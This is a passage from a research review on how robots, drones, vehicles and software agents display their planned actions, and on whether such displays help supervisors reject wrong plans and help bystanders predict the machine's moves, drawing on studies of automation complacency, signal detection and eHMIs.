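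A robot can project the route from its own planner onto the floor ahead with a projector or laser. Passers-by need no equipment to see it. An augmented-reality headset can also draw in mid-air, but only the wearer sees the result. One system in the review showed small spheres along the route from a robot's gripper to its destination, and a translucent red sphere around the arm to mark the space where the arm would move. Pascher and colleagues expect projection to suit groups better than headsets, though nearly all the studies they found involved one robot and one person.

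Lights are cheaper but convey less. One mobile robot flashed lights before changing direction, much like a car, and another had a coloured strip that served as a progress bar for the distance left to its destination. Text and speech can be much more specific. A humanoid robot that shared a set of bins with a human worker showed the number of the bin it would go to next, and another robot warned people aloud before it touched them. However, speech is gone once the robot finishes speaking, whereas a path on the floor can stay visible while the robot follows it, so people can keep checking the robot's movement against it.

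Some of these displays still require the observer to make an inference. In 105 of the 172 cases, the signal was tied to a position or direction in the surroundings, as a projected path is. In the other 67, people had to connect the signal to the surroundings themselves. They might have to find bin 3 after seeing "bin 3", or know what it means when a strip turns blue. The claim that explicit display needs no inference is therefore strongest for signals drawn where the robot will act.

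The review also includes some signals that are not displays in this sense. The robot's body alone produced 50 of the 172 signals, some through legible motion. Another 64 came from equipment attached to the robot, 50 from devices that people wore or carried, and 8 from equipment installed in the surroundings.

### Three levels of information about a plan

A supervisor who has to approve a plan needs to know more than the next movement. Chen and colleagues' three-level Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model therefore adds the agent's reasoning and expected outcomes to the plan. They apply the model to IMPACT, a prototype interface that lets one person supervise several unmanned vehicles. The operator calls up a ready-made manoeuvre with a short command, often spoken, and the software plans how to carry it out.

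Suppose somebody reports damage to a bridge at night and the operator orders an inspection. Drone A is closer, but the software proposes sending drone B.

At level 1, the operator sees the goal, drone B's role, its fuel and speed, and its route on a map. An earlier interface that Chen and colleagues describe showed a proposed route as a dashed line, which became solid once the operator confirmed it, so the operator could tell a proposal from a decision. With level 1 information, the operator knows what drone B will do but may wonder why the software didn't choose the nearer drone.

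In one design for Level 2, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner it can arrive, and more solid the better its equipment suits the task. Drone A can arrive sooner but has no thermal camera, so its icon is large but faint. Drone B's icon is smaller and solid. A grid of coloured blocks shows how much fuel each part of the plan will use, and a red line marks the reserve that the drone must keep.

At level 3, the operator sees when drone B should reach the bridge and how likely the inspection is to succeed. A wide band around part of the route marks where the drone may not follow it exactly. A colour code shows that the weather report used for the plan is several hours old. An operator who knows the wind has picked up since then has a reason to reject a plan whose route and reasoning looked fine.

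The levels can be shown separately. Chen and colleagues suggest that when there is little time, the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough. They warn that every addition gives the operator more to read, although software can reduce the work by calculating outcomes that the operator would otherwise have to estimate.

Uncertainty is particularly hard to display well. A rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, even though it cuts failures from one in 20 attempts to one in 100. Chen and colleagues recommend graphics and ranges over single numbers, and extra training for people who must interpret extreme probabilities. Although they favour these displays, they also describe an air-traffic study in which symbols for uncertainty helped people judge, but adding the projected path did not significantly improve their accuracy.

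### Written plans in software agents

Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent, shows the user a written plan before it opens any pages. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use it to find out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year.

Suppose the agent proposes to look up the price of the passes, look up the price of day tickets, multiply the day-ticket price by four and compare the two totals. At this stage, which the designers call co-planning, the user can rewrite any of the steps. A parent might add, "Check whether the two-year-old needs a ticket." If the agent had started work without showing its plan, the parent might have had to work out from the total that it had assumed the child needed one.

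Once the agent starts, the user can watch the browser live and read the agent's description of each action, with links to screenshots of the pages it visited. The agent stops for approval before any action it can't reverse, including payments. Users can catch different mistakes when they review the plan than when they approve an action. The plan covers the whole task, but the agent writes it before seeing any website, so it may omit the price or the type of ticket. These details are settled by the time the agent asks to pay, but the user is then judging only the last step of a long process.

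Some important choices fall between the two, such as which of several passes to compare, which the agent may have to decide. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that such decisions can affect the answer without seeming important enough to interrupt the user. Interrupting for all of them would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Eight of the 12 people in their first study wanted to do something else while the slow system ran. This makes showing a plan at the start more attractive, because users are still at the screen to see it.

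In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a lighter form of plan preview in ChatGPT with its model GPT-5.4 Thinking. For longer and more complex requests, the model began by outlining its approach, as the company's coding agent Codex already did. Users could add instructions or change the model's direction while it worked. OpenAI's announcement mentions no pause for approval, so users had to read the outline and react while the work continued.

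This design is reasonable for a written answer, since a late correction wastes only some computing time. It would be riskier for an agent that was already sending emails or filling in forms. GPT-5.4 could also operate a computer, and for this use OpenAI let developers set rules for when the model should ask for confirmation, based on how much risk they would accept.

Some robots now also produce a plan that people could read. Their controllers are neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Researchers have trained some of these networks to write out the steps of a task before moving. They have trained others to generate an image of how the scene should look a moment later, then produce movements that lead there. The usual aim is to make the robot perform better, but a screen could also show the steps or image to a supervisor. An image may be the better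 warning when words are ambiguous. If a full cup and an empty one are on a table, "pick up the cup" could refer to either, but a picture of the gripper around the full cup shows which one is meant. Either kind of preview is useful only if the robot's movements then follow it.

### What would count against explicit display

Chen and colleagues, who support these displays, set a fairly demanding test for them. Supervisors should accept more of the accurate plans, override more of the inaccurate ones, and make the right adjustment when they override. They explicitly do not expect trust to rise, because a good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less.

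A display could fail this test and still appear to help. For example, a supervisor might review 100 plans, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without a display, the supervisor accepts 70 of the right plans and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, making 80 good decisions. With a display, the supervisor accepts 78 of the right plans but rejects only 4 of the wrong ones. That makes 82 good decisions, but 16 wrong plans now get through instead of 10. By Chen and colleagues' standard, this would count against the display.

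Woods and Sarter consider a display to have failed if people still learn about a problem from the machine's behaviour. Their critical test is whether the display helps people notice things they were not looking for or expecting, which is more than answering an experimenter's question correctly. Someone told to check the date on a ticket order will probably notice if it is wrong, so a user with no particular reason to suspect an error is a better test of whether the plan makes it visible.

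The timing of the extra work matters too. Woods and Sarter observe that people need more information, and have to communicate more, as a situation becomes more unusual or urgent. A display that is hard to read therefore takes up most of their attention when they can least spare it. A display that helped in calm conditions but hindered in an emergency would be a poor choice for a cockpit. Warner compared predictive displays with an ordinary display, and called for further studies comparing them with partly automatic systems and better conventional displays. If one of these did as well, there would be less reason to show people a prediction.

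Finally, supervisors must be able to act on what they see. Woods and Sarter warn that people who can see a machine's reasoning but can't direct it are not much better off. Such people may know exactly what is wrong with the machine's solution but be able to fix it only by taking over entirely, often when the situation is already getting worse. Woods and Sarter want people to be able to change part of the plan and leave the rest to the machine. In the bridge inspection, the operator would move drone B's route out of the wind and let the software recalculate the fuel.

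## The view that a displayed plan can weaken scrutiny

An operator who moves drone B's route out of the wind has read the plan, compared it with something they know, and found a fault. Sceptics doubt that people will keep checking plans this carefully when the software is usually right, and some suspect that a well-presented plan makes them less likely to do so. This doubt about human supervision long predates software agents and comes from research on industrial plants and cockpits.

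### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described plants where computers did most of the controlling, while operators watched and took over when something went wrong. Designers may automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. These include noticing and handling rare faults, which is often the hardest part of the job.

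People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when there is little to see. Making operators fill in a log was a classic way to keep them attentive, but she notes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. Someone out of practice makes the output swing above and below the target, and can't easily tell whether the machine is faulty or they have misjudged their adjustments. They also lack a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel.

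Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. A travel clerk who has booked hundreds of trips would notice that a plan allows too little time to change planes, but a successor who has only approved an agent's bookings might miss it.

Bainbridge also considered whether a display could help by showing operators the values the process should have. She thought this would raise the same problems in another form. Operators won't watch the screen if the computer hardly ever fails. If the computer can work out the correct values, it can also check the process against them. The operator still can't tell whether the computer has worked them out correctly.

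Bainbridge's most radical objection is that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for a decision, the supervisor's judgement can't settle which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". It is sometimes possible, because people can often check work they couldn't do themselves, and they may have information that the software doesn't. But the objection is hard to answer when judging the plan takes expertise that the supervisor lacks.

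### Complacency and deference

In this research, complacency means checking a machine too little because it has been reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments, found that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

It can be sensible to attend to something other than the plan. If checking a plan takes a minute, a perfect checker spends five minutes for each error found when one plan in five is wrong, and more than three hours when one in 200 is wrong. As the agent improves, checking becomes less worthwhile, and the person has less practice at it when an error does come. One regular user of AI tools told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

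People can also defer to a machine's advice while paying close attention. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a program for rerouting flights around bad weather. All three showed routes on a weather map, with the fuel and time each would take. In the first version, pilots sketched their own routes. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them. In the third, the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

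In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had storms in its way, and the computer automatically proposed a poor route. The route went east between two severe thunderstorms that might have merged, because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose this route, compared with three of the ten who used the second version and four of the ten who received the automatic proposal.

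Smith, McCoy and colleagues reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that, in the same study, one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The counts were four pilots and one, a difference that could easily arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.30).

Nine of the ten pilots who received the proposal worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the ten who could only sketch, so they were not accepting it blindly. Several produced a western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then chose the computer's route without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. Layton and colleagues concluded that "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation.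 The pilots seem to have treated the proposal as the default and examined the alternatives more strictly than the proposal.

Withholding proposals can also lead to worse choices. In another case, where the computer's route was good, all ten pilots who received it automatically went the right way round the storm. Four of the ten who could only sketch went the other way, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. The study doesn't isolate the effect of showing a plan, because the computer's proposal was both a display and advice. It is better evidence about deference to advice than about what happens when an agent reveals a plan it would have followed anyway.

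### When a wrong plan reads well

Sceptics also worry that people may take a sensible-looking written plan as evidence that the agent is competent. A language model can write a fluent plan for a job that it will get wrong. Plans are often a fairer way to judge people, since somebody who can explain how they will rewire a kitchen probably knows something about wiring.

If wrong plans read well almost as often as right ones, a supervisor learns little from finding that a plan reads well. Suppose 80% of an agent's plans are right, and 95% of the right plans and 90% of the wrong ones read well. Out of 100 plans, 76 are right and read well, and 18 are wrong and read well. A supervisor who was 80% sure that a plan was right before reading it should therefore be only 81% sure (76/94) after finding that it reads well. If reading the plan makes them much more confident than that, the display has misled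 them, even if every sentence in it is true.

People who can check a plan against something they already know don't have to rely on this impression. Someone buying museum tickets knows which day they want, so they can spot the wrong day however well the rest of the plan reads. But they may not know whether the agent has picked the cheapest ticket, and then they can judge only whether its method sounds sensible. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to verify an agent's answers, those who accepted wrong ones often cited its "reasonable" process.

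This doesn't yet show that displays do harm, because people who never see a plan may accept just as many errors. The sceptics claim that people accept more errors with a display than without one.

### Sensitivity and response bias

As in the earlier example of 100 plans, a display can lead to more good decisions and still let more wrong plans through. Suppose a supervisor decides whether an agent should go ahead with each of 100 tasks, and the agent's plans for 20 of them are wrong. Without a display, the supervisor knows little more than what each task is, but accepts 90% of the right plans and rejects 50% of the wrong ones. With a persuasive display, the supervisor accepts 97% of the right plans and rejects 27% of the wrong ones.

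| | Without a display | With a persuasive display |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 77.6 |
| Wrong plans rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 5.4 |
| Good decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 83 |
| Wrong plans let through | 10 | 14.6 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Threshold for accepting a plan | 0 | −0.61 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a standard method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one answer. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies it to people who work with automatic classifiers. Here, the model is that each plan gives the supervisor an impression of how sound it is. These impressions have an average of 0 for wrong plans and a higher average for right plans, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The supervisor accepts any plan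 whose impression is above some threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At zero, the supervisor can't tell right plans from wrong ones at all. It can be calculated from the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(share of right plans accepted) − z(share of wrong plans accepted)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. Without the display, d′ is z(0.90) − z(0.50) = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. With it, d′ is z(0.97) − z(0.73) = 1.88 − 0.61 = 1.27. The supervisor can tell right plans from wrong ones almost exactly as well as before. But the supervisor's response bias has changed. The threshold has fallen from 0 to −0.61, so weaker plans now pass.

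With the display, the supervisor accepts 5.6 more right plans and 4.6 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong plan is more than about 1.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the supervisor does better without the display. Most people would surely consider a payment to the wrong account far more than 1.2 times as bad as spending a minute asking the agent to try again.

A lower threshold isn't always worse, however. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best threshold for this supervisor is about −0.44, which is closer to the one they use with the display. If accepting a wrong plan is five times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the best threshold is about 0.8, and the supervisor was already accepting too many plans before the display was added.

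Real decision aids have a similar effect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares aids that recommend an answer with aids built around hypotheses. People were about equally accurate overall with both, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide.

A study of planned-action displays should therefore report separately how many right plans and how many wrong plans people accepted. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for advice, and counts only cases where the person's own first decision differed from the machine's. This is useful because people who already agreed with the machine reveal little about its influence. Experimenters could do the same with plans by asking supervisors, before showing them the agent's plan, how they would do the task.

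Experimenters would also need many wrong plans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rejection rate from 50% to 27%, they need roughly 70 independent judgements of wrong plans with the display and 70 without it. If only one plan in five is wrong, they need about 350 judgements in each condition. A smaller study that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one.

### Better displays and independent standards

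Those who favour displays reply that the sceptics' evidence comes mostly from poor displays. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed inappropriate feedback for the difficulties that others attributed to too much automation. In his view, machines could take over control but couldn't handle every abnormality, or give the continual feedback that people naturally give each other when they work together. He wanted designers to assume that errors will happen and to keep operators informed throughout. He also wrote, in a later essay about automated cars, that supervisors learn to be complacent when automation does nearly everything.

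A presentation on NASA's website makes a similar case. It accepts that more automation brings larger benefits when the machine works and larger problems when it fails. It then proposes that transparency could reduce the problems while keeping the benefits, and asks whether this is "a free lunch".

Showing projected outcomes and uncertainty, which Chen and colleagues include in their third level of transparency, could also give supervisors the standard they lack for judging a plan. Few people can tell at a glance whether a line on a weather map is a good route, but pilots know that they must keep well clear of thunderstorms. If the display had shown how close the aircraft might come to each storm under several possible forecasts, the pilots could have checked the eastern route against that rule. Layton and colleagues suggested a simpler aid, a warning when a route passes too near a developing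 storm. They also suggested that the computer show the best route on each side of the storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They cautioned that pilots might then fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

A sceptic can answer that the projection usually comes from the same software as the plan. The flight planner treated the forecast as certain, so its projection would have shown the aircraft passing safely between the storms, with no uncertainty. That could have made the poor route more persuasive. A projection is a much better check if it uses information that the planner doesn't, such as a second forecast.

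Supervisors could check the machine independently by working out their own answer, but then the machine saves them little effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work.

An experiment could test these claims by giving supervisors the same mixture of right and wrong plans with and without a display. The wrong plans should appear without warning after a long run of good ones, while the supervisors have other work to do. If people still accept about 90% of right plans but reject 70% of wrong ones instead of 50%, d′ rises from 1.28 to 1.81, and the display has improved their judgement. If they accept more of both and d′ stays the same, the sceptics are right about that display. If the sceptics are also right about plausibility, the extra errors should come from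 wrong plans that read well and that supervisors cannot check independently.

Another group could see outcomes projected from a separate source of information. If this group rejected more wrong plans than people who saw the planner's own projections, and accepted as many right ones, designers would do better to add an independent check than to show the agent's plan in more detail.

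## Do bystanders and co-workers predict the next move better?

Bystanders and co-workers mostly need to anticipate what a machine will do so that they can keep out of its way, rather than approve its plans. Experimenters can test this without making the machine do anything wrong, so these studies are much easier to run than studies of how well supervisors reject bad plans. People generally predict the machine's next move better from explicit displays than from its movement, though some of the comparisons are uneven.

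### Body language, lights, speech and text

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Shimizu and colleagues compared several signals on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in four situations: meeting a pedestrian at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone, and starting to move. Within each situation, the robot followed the same path and the researchers changed only the signals.

The robot could lean or stretch its arm in the direction it was about to turn, or bow, crouch or sit to show that it would give way. Lights could indicate a direction or a readiness to yield. The robot could also show a short phrase such as "TURNING LEFT" on a display or speak it in a synthetic voice. Some clips combined signals that either agreed or contradicted each other.

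The researchers made 78 clips of about ten seconds, and 210 people each watched ten of them online. After each clip, people chose what the robot would do next from six answers: turn left, turn right, move straight ahead, let the pedestrian go ahead, stop or stay stopped, or something else. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were and how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people.

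| Signal | Correct predictions (approximate) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 |
| Body motion | 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | 58% | Not significantly different from no signal |
| Speech | 82% | Above 5.5 |
| Text | 88% | Above 5.5 |

Every kind of signal improved accuracy significantly. Adding a second signal that agreed with the text, speech or lights did not improve accuracy further. Confidence, however, was highest, at about 6.1, when two explicit signals agreed. The extra signal seems to have reassured people without giving them new information.

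People who saw no signal were right about one time in seven, slightly less often than if they had guessed at random among the six answers. They still rated their confidence above the middle of the scale, perhaps because they assumed that the robot would keep doing what it was doing. Body motion tripled accuracy but made people slightly less confident. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people did not consistently find the movements reliable. The drop in confidence may have been a good thing, because people with no signal were far too confident, and someone who knows they can't read a robot is more likely to wait and see what it does.

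Trust averaged about 4.5 with no signal and above 5 with text or speech, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

Contradictory signals had less effect than the researchers expected. In one clip, the text announced a right turn while the robot's body turned left. People were less confident than when the signals agreed, especially if the body contradicted an explicit signal, but no less confident than when they saw no signal. Trust fell only slightly. This is a little worrying because a contradiction means at least one signal is wrong. If a robot's display were faulty, its movement might be the only warning, and these viewers don't seem to have been very alarmed by it.

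The large advantage of text should be discounted somewhat, because the experiment compared text under very good conditions with a first attempt at body language. The robot's display was enlarged and easy to see in every clip, and people were watching in order to answer a question about it. One of the possible answers was "Turn Left", so somebody who had just read "TURNING LEFT" had almost nothing to predict. The researchers say that online video may overestimate how well explicit signals work in person, where people may not speak the language, hear the voice over the traffic, or stand where they can see the screen. They didn't optimise the body movements for legibility, as a planner like Dragan and Srinivasa's would have done for a robot arm.

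Some of the phrases may also have been unclear. "PEDESTRIAN CROSSING" could mean that the robot is letting somebody cross, or it could just name the place where they are standing. A robot announcing something more complicated than a turn would probably have this problem more often.

Even with these caveats, a sign that people can see and read should convey a turn better than a lean does. The 44-point gap between text and body motion is much less certain because it depends on how the researchers designed each signal.

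Other studies don't give quite the same ranking. Pascher and colleagues describe one in which Koay and colleagues used a robot dog to guide people with hearing loss. Its head movements were better than a flashing light strip at getting people to follow, apparently because they were easier to interpret. Aubert and colleagues studied the humanoid robot, mentioned earlier, that shows a co-worker the number of its next bin. The number worked best when combined with movement that indicated the bin.

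Aubert and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that a second signal added nothing for Spot. Text alone already brought Spot's viewers to 88%, so a second signal had little room to help. A worker at a row of bins may be looking down at their work when the number changes, and the arm's movement then gives them a second chance to see where the robot is going.

### Routes and arm movements in augmented reality

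An augmented-reality headset can show a robot's curved route through a room or the changing position of every joint in its arm, which are harder to describe in a phrase than a left turn. *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality* (Szafir, 2019) describes an experiment on flying robots that Szafir published with Walker and colleagues in 2018.

In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Wei, 2019), 60 people, 12 in each of five groups, shared a set of workstations with a small flying robot. They had eight minutes to make as many strings of beads as possible. If the robot came to the station they were using, they had to move at least two metres away and wait for it to leave. People who could tell where the robot was going could choose a different station and avoid the interruption.

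Everyone wore a headset, and four of the groups saw something in it:

- one group saw the planned route as a series of points in the air, with timers for the robot's arrival and departure;
- one saw an arrow that showed where the robot was about to fly;
- one saw the robot as a large flying eye, which looked towards where it was going;
- one saw a small radar-like map of where the robot was at that moment.

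The fifth group saw only the real robot, but knew that it always faced the way it was flying.

People lost significantly less time to interruptions with the route (p < 0.001), the arrow (p < 0.001) and the eye (p = 0.003) than with no display. The map, which showed only the robot's present position, made no significant difference (p = 0.104). This supports the idea that people benefited from knowing the robot's future position. The route may have helped partly because of its timers, since someone who knows the robot will leave a station in 20 seconds can start a string elsewhere and come back.

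The clarity ratings don't closely match the time savings. Only the group that saw the full route rated the robot's intentions as significantly clearer than the group with no display did. The arrow and the eye saved people time but didn't significantly raise clarity ratings, though a study with groups of only 12 people could easily miss a real gain. If Szafir and his colleagues had used only questionnaires, they might have concluded that the arrow didn't help.

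Measuring lost time let people do their own work without being stopped every few seconds to be asked where the robot was going. But the measure is indirect, because it mixes how well people predicted the robot with how well they planned around it. The experiment also involved only one person and one robot at a time. Szafir says it is an open question whether the designs would work with more people or robots, and the routes of five drones could easily become a tangle.

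Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, asked 32 novices to judge whether planned movements of a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged 14 movements, not knowing that exactly half would hit something. The blocks partly hid one another, so nobody could see them all properly from one place.

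Participants judged the same 14 movements in three ways. With the headset, they saw a trail of virtual arms over the real table and could walk around it. With the monitor, they saw the same trail in a computer model of the scene and changed the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard. The real arm stayed still in both cases. With no display, they watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they thought it would hit a block.

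| | Headset | Monitor | No display, with a stop button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Average time to decide | 12.0 seconds | 19.4 seconds | Not comparable |

The headset was significantly better than both alternatives on accuracy and sensitivity. Because sensitivity nearly doubled between the monitor and the headset, people really did become better at telling safe movements from collisions. They also decided 38% faster. (An earlier version of the paper, *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), gives this as 62%, apparently because it divides the 7.4 seconds saved by the shorter time instead of the longer one.)

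The monitor displayed the same plan but was not significantly better than watching the arm on accuracy (p = 0.065) or sensitivity (p = 0.38), which suggests that displaying a plan is not enough. Many participants found it cumbersome or confusing to move around the virtual scene with a mouse. To judge a collision, people had to compare the arm's path with the blocks, and the headset showed both in the same place.

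The comparison between the headset and the stop button is weaker than the one between the headset and the monitor. Everyone used the stop button first, so they had already seen the same 14 movements at least once before they put on the headset. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because it should have helped with the monitor too. Rosen and colleagues also warn that judging a moving arm differs from judging a still picture of its path.

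People with the headset still got about one judgement in four wrong. The virtual arm didn't always line up with the real one, partly because the researchers aligned them by hand, and the image drifted by several centimetres over long periods. An error of this size matters a lot when judging whether the arm will clip the corner of a block, but not much when judging which side of the table it is heading for.

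### Robots that touch people

Someone being washed or fed by a robot needs to know more than where its arm is going. They might also want to know how hard it will press or whether to open their mouth. Neither is easy to draw, so Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues (2025), in *CoRI*, had the robot explain its movements in speech.

The system receives a camera image and the planned path, speed and force of the robot's hand, but no description of the task. It divides the path wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact begins or ends, or the hand pauses for more than two seconds. It draws each part over the camera image, using colours to show speed and force. A model that can interpret images describes the drawing and infers the purpose of the movement, and a language model turns the description into one sentence for each part.

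Sixteen people tried the system on three tasks. A robot rubbed a dry washcloth along their arm, moved a clipper with a harmless plastic head over it, or brought them a spoonful of food. Each task had two versions that differed in ways the person might care about. In one version of the bathing task, the robot washed from wrist to elbow with increasing force. In the other, it kept the force constant and then continued towards the shoulder at a higher speed.

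Each person experienced every version with CoRI's sentences, with no speech, and with a simple script that named the nearest body part, such as "I'm moving towards your elbow." They rated CoRI significantly higher than both alternatives on how well they understood what the robot was going to do and how confident they felt predicting its next action (p < 0.01 for each comparison). Most of CoRI's ratings were close to the maximum of 7.

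These ratings measure how well people thought they understood the robot. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether people could predict its actions, such as whether it would stop at the elbow. Confidence and accuracy can differ, as body motion made Spot's viewers much more accurate but less confident. The study also didn't examine trust, comfort or perceived safety, which seem especially important when a machine is holding something near a person's face. The script was a weak comparison because it left out force, speed and what the person should do. The study gives good reason to think people prefer a fuller explanation, but it doesn't establish that they predict the robot's behaviour better with one.

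CoRI has to infer the robot's purpose from a picture, so its explanations could be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked them by writing a full description of each part of each movement and having another language model estimate the probability that CoRI's explanation followed from it. This probability averaged 0.95 for all three tasks, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for summaries written from the full descriptions. The explanations therefore seem to have been about as faithful as the test could show, although the robot followed a fixed plan on only six different paths.

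The timing gives people little chance to object. The robot speaks its first sentence before it moves, but it starts each later movement halfway through the sentence describing it. If the sentence takes six seconds, the arm starts moving after three. A person with a sore shoulder might not hear the word "shoulder" until the washcloth is already moving towards it. This is adequate for preparing someone, but it would be a poor way to ask for their consent.

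### Displays on automated vehicles

Pedestrians often look to a driver for a nod or a wave before they cross, but an automated vehicle may have no driver. Designers have therefore proposed external displays, called external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs), that show people whether the vehicle will stop.

When a vehicle does stop, such a display can save pedestrians time. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) compared automated vehicles with different exteriors. When a vehicle was going to yield, people made their crossing decision more than a second faster if it displayed a moving picture of a pedestrian than if it had one of the other exteriors. They rated the picture's clarity at 8.73 out of 9.

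A flashing picture of a vehicle, shown on a vehicle that was not going to yield, also seemed significantly clearer to people, but it did not significantly change how long they took to decide. The paper concludes that pedestrians rely mainly on the vehicle's movement. The display may also have had little to add, since most people don't need a sign to tell them not to walk in front of a car that isn't slowing down. In either case, the display was more useful for inviting people to cross than for warning them not to.

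A display that wrongly invites a pedestrian to cross is dangerous. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2022) studied what they call misuse, in which a pedestrian enters the road by uncritically following the display's message. Sixty people each took part in 50 crossing trials in a simulator that surrounds the pedestrian with projected images. Kaleefathullah and colleagues concluded that displays announcing what a vehicle will do encourage people to cross early, and warned that people may come to rely too much on the display and too little on the vehicle's own movement.

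This behaviour is understandable, because a pedestrian who has met 40 vehicles with such a display, all of which stopped as announced, has good evidence that the next one will stop too. But the display saves time by letting people decide before the vehicle has visibly slowed down, which also puts them at risk if the display is faulty. Waiting to see the vehicle brake avoids that risk but loses much of the second that the display would have saved. If they don't wait, they could be stepping in front of a vehicle that covers about 14 metres in that second at 50 kilometres an hour.

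Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend educating people about what the displays can do. It would help if people learned to use the display to get ready to cross and the vehicle's braking to decide whether to go. But they would hear this only as a warning, while learning from every ordinary crossing that the display was enough. The experiment with Spot also gives some reason to doubt that education would work, because people who saw the robot's body contradict its text or lights were no less confident than people who saw no signal.

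An accurate display can also mislead people. On a multi-lane road, the vehicle in the nearest lane may stop and truthfully signal that it has stopped while another vehicle keeps coming in the next lane. A pedestrian who takes the signal as permission to cross could walk into the second vehicle's path. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) studied this situation in virtual reality while tracking where people looked.

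Egocentric displays, which tell pedestrians what they can do (for example, "Walk"), misled people significantly more often than allocentric displays, which describe what the vehicle is doing (for example, "Stopping"). This was true whichever of the two lanes the message came from. It makes sense, because "Walk" is advice about the whole road from a vehicle that may have no information about what the others will do, while "Stopping" describes only one vehicle and leaves the pedestrian to think about the rest.

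People were also less likely to be misled if the vehicle in the lane they were dealing with had its own display. This is probably because they then relied less on the message from the other lane, according to *Are eHMIs always helpful?*. But for years, many of the vehicles on a real road would be ordinary cars without a display.

The distinction applies to robots too. A robot that displays its route lets a warehouse worker decide whether it is safe to walk past. If it displays "Safe to pass", responsibility for that decision shifts to the robot, whose sensors may not have detected a forklift. Designers who want people to keep checking for themselves have good reason to display the machine's action without adding advice.

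### Working around the machine or stopping it

Most of these people used what they learned to change their own behaviour. Pedestrians crossed or waited, and the people stringing beads moved to another station. In their review, Pascher and colleagues call the purpose of such signals "coexistence" when the person is a bystander or a co-worker with a separate task. They cite a study by Chadalavada and colleagues in which a mobile robot projected information about its intended movement. People could choose safer walking paths and get closer to the robot without triggering its safety shutdown.

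A display can succeed by this standard without helping people notice or correct the machine's mistakes. If the flying robot had set off for the wrong workstation, someone who could see its route would still have moved out of its way in time and lost no beads. That would have counted as a success for the display, even though the robot went on to do the wrong job. The participants couldn't redirect the robot, which always had priority, and they had no way to know which station it was supposed to visit.

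The collision experiment comes closest to testing correction, because half of the movements were wrong and participants had to say which. It provides evidence that a well-placed display can help people recognise a bad plan. But participants knew exactly what kind of fault to look for, had nothing else to do, and faced no penalty for a mistake. With faults so frequent, they also had little chance to become complacent. The complete system lets a user reject a path and ask for another, or say "move" to approve it, but Rosen and colleagues didn't include this in the experiment.

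Displays inside an automated car inform the driver, who has much more power to intervene than a pedestrian. If the dashboard shows that the car is about to change lanes, the driver can cancel the manoeuvre, whereas a pedestrian who sees a bad decision coming can only stay on the kerb. But the driver needs to judge whether the gap in the next lane is large enough, and an arrow pointing left doesn't help with that.

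## Do supervisors reject more wrong plans?

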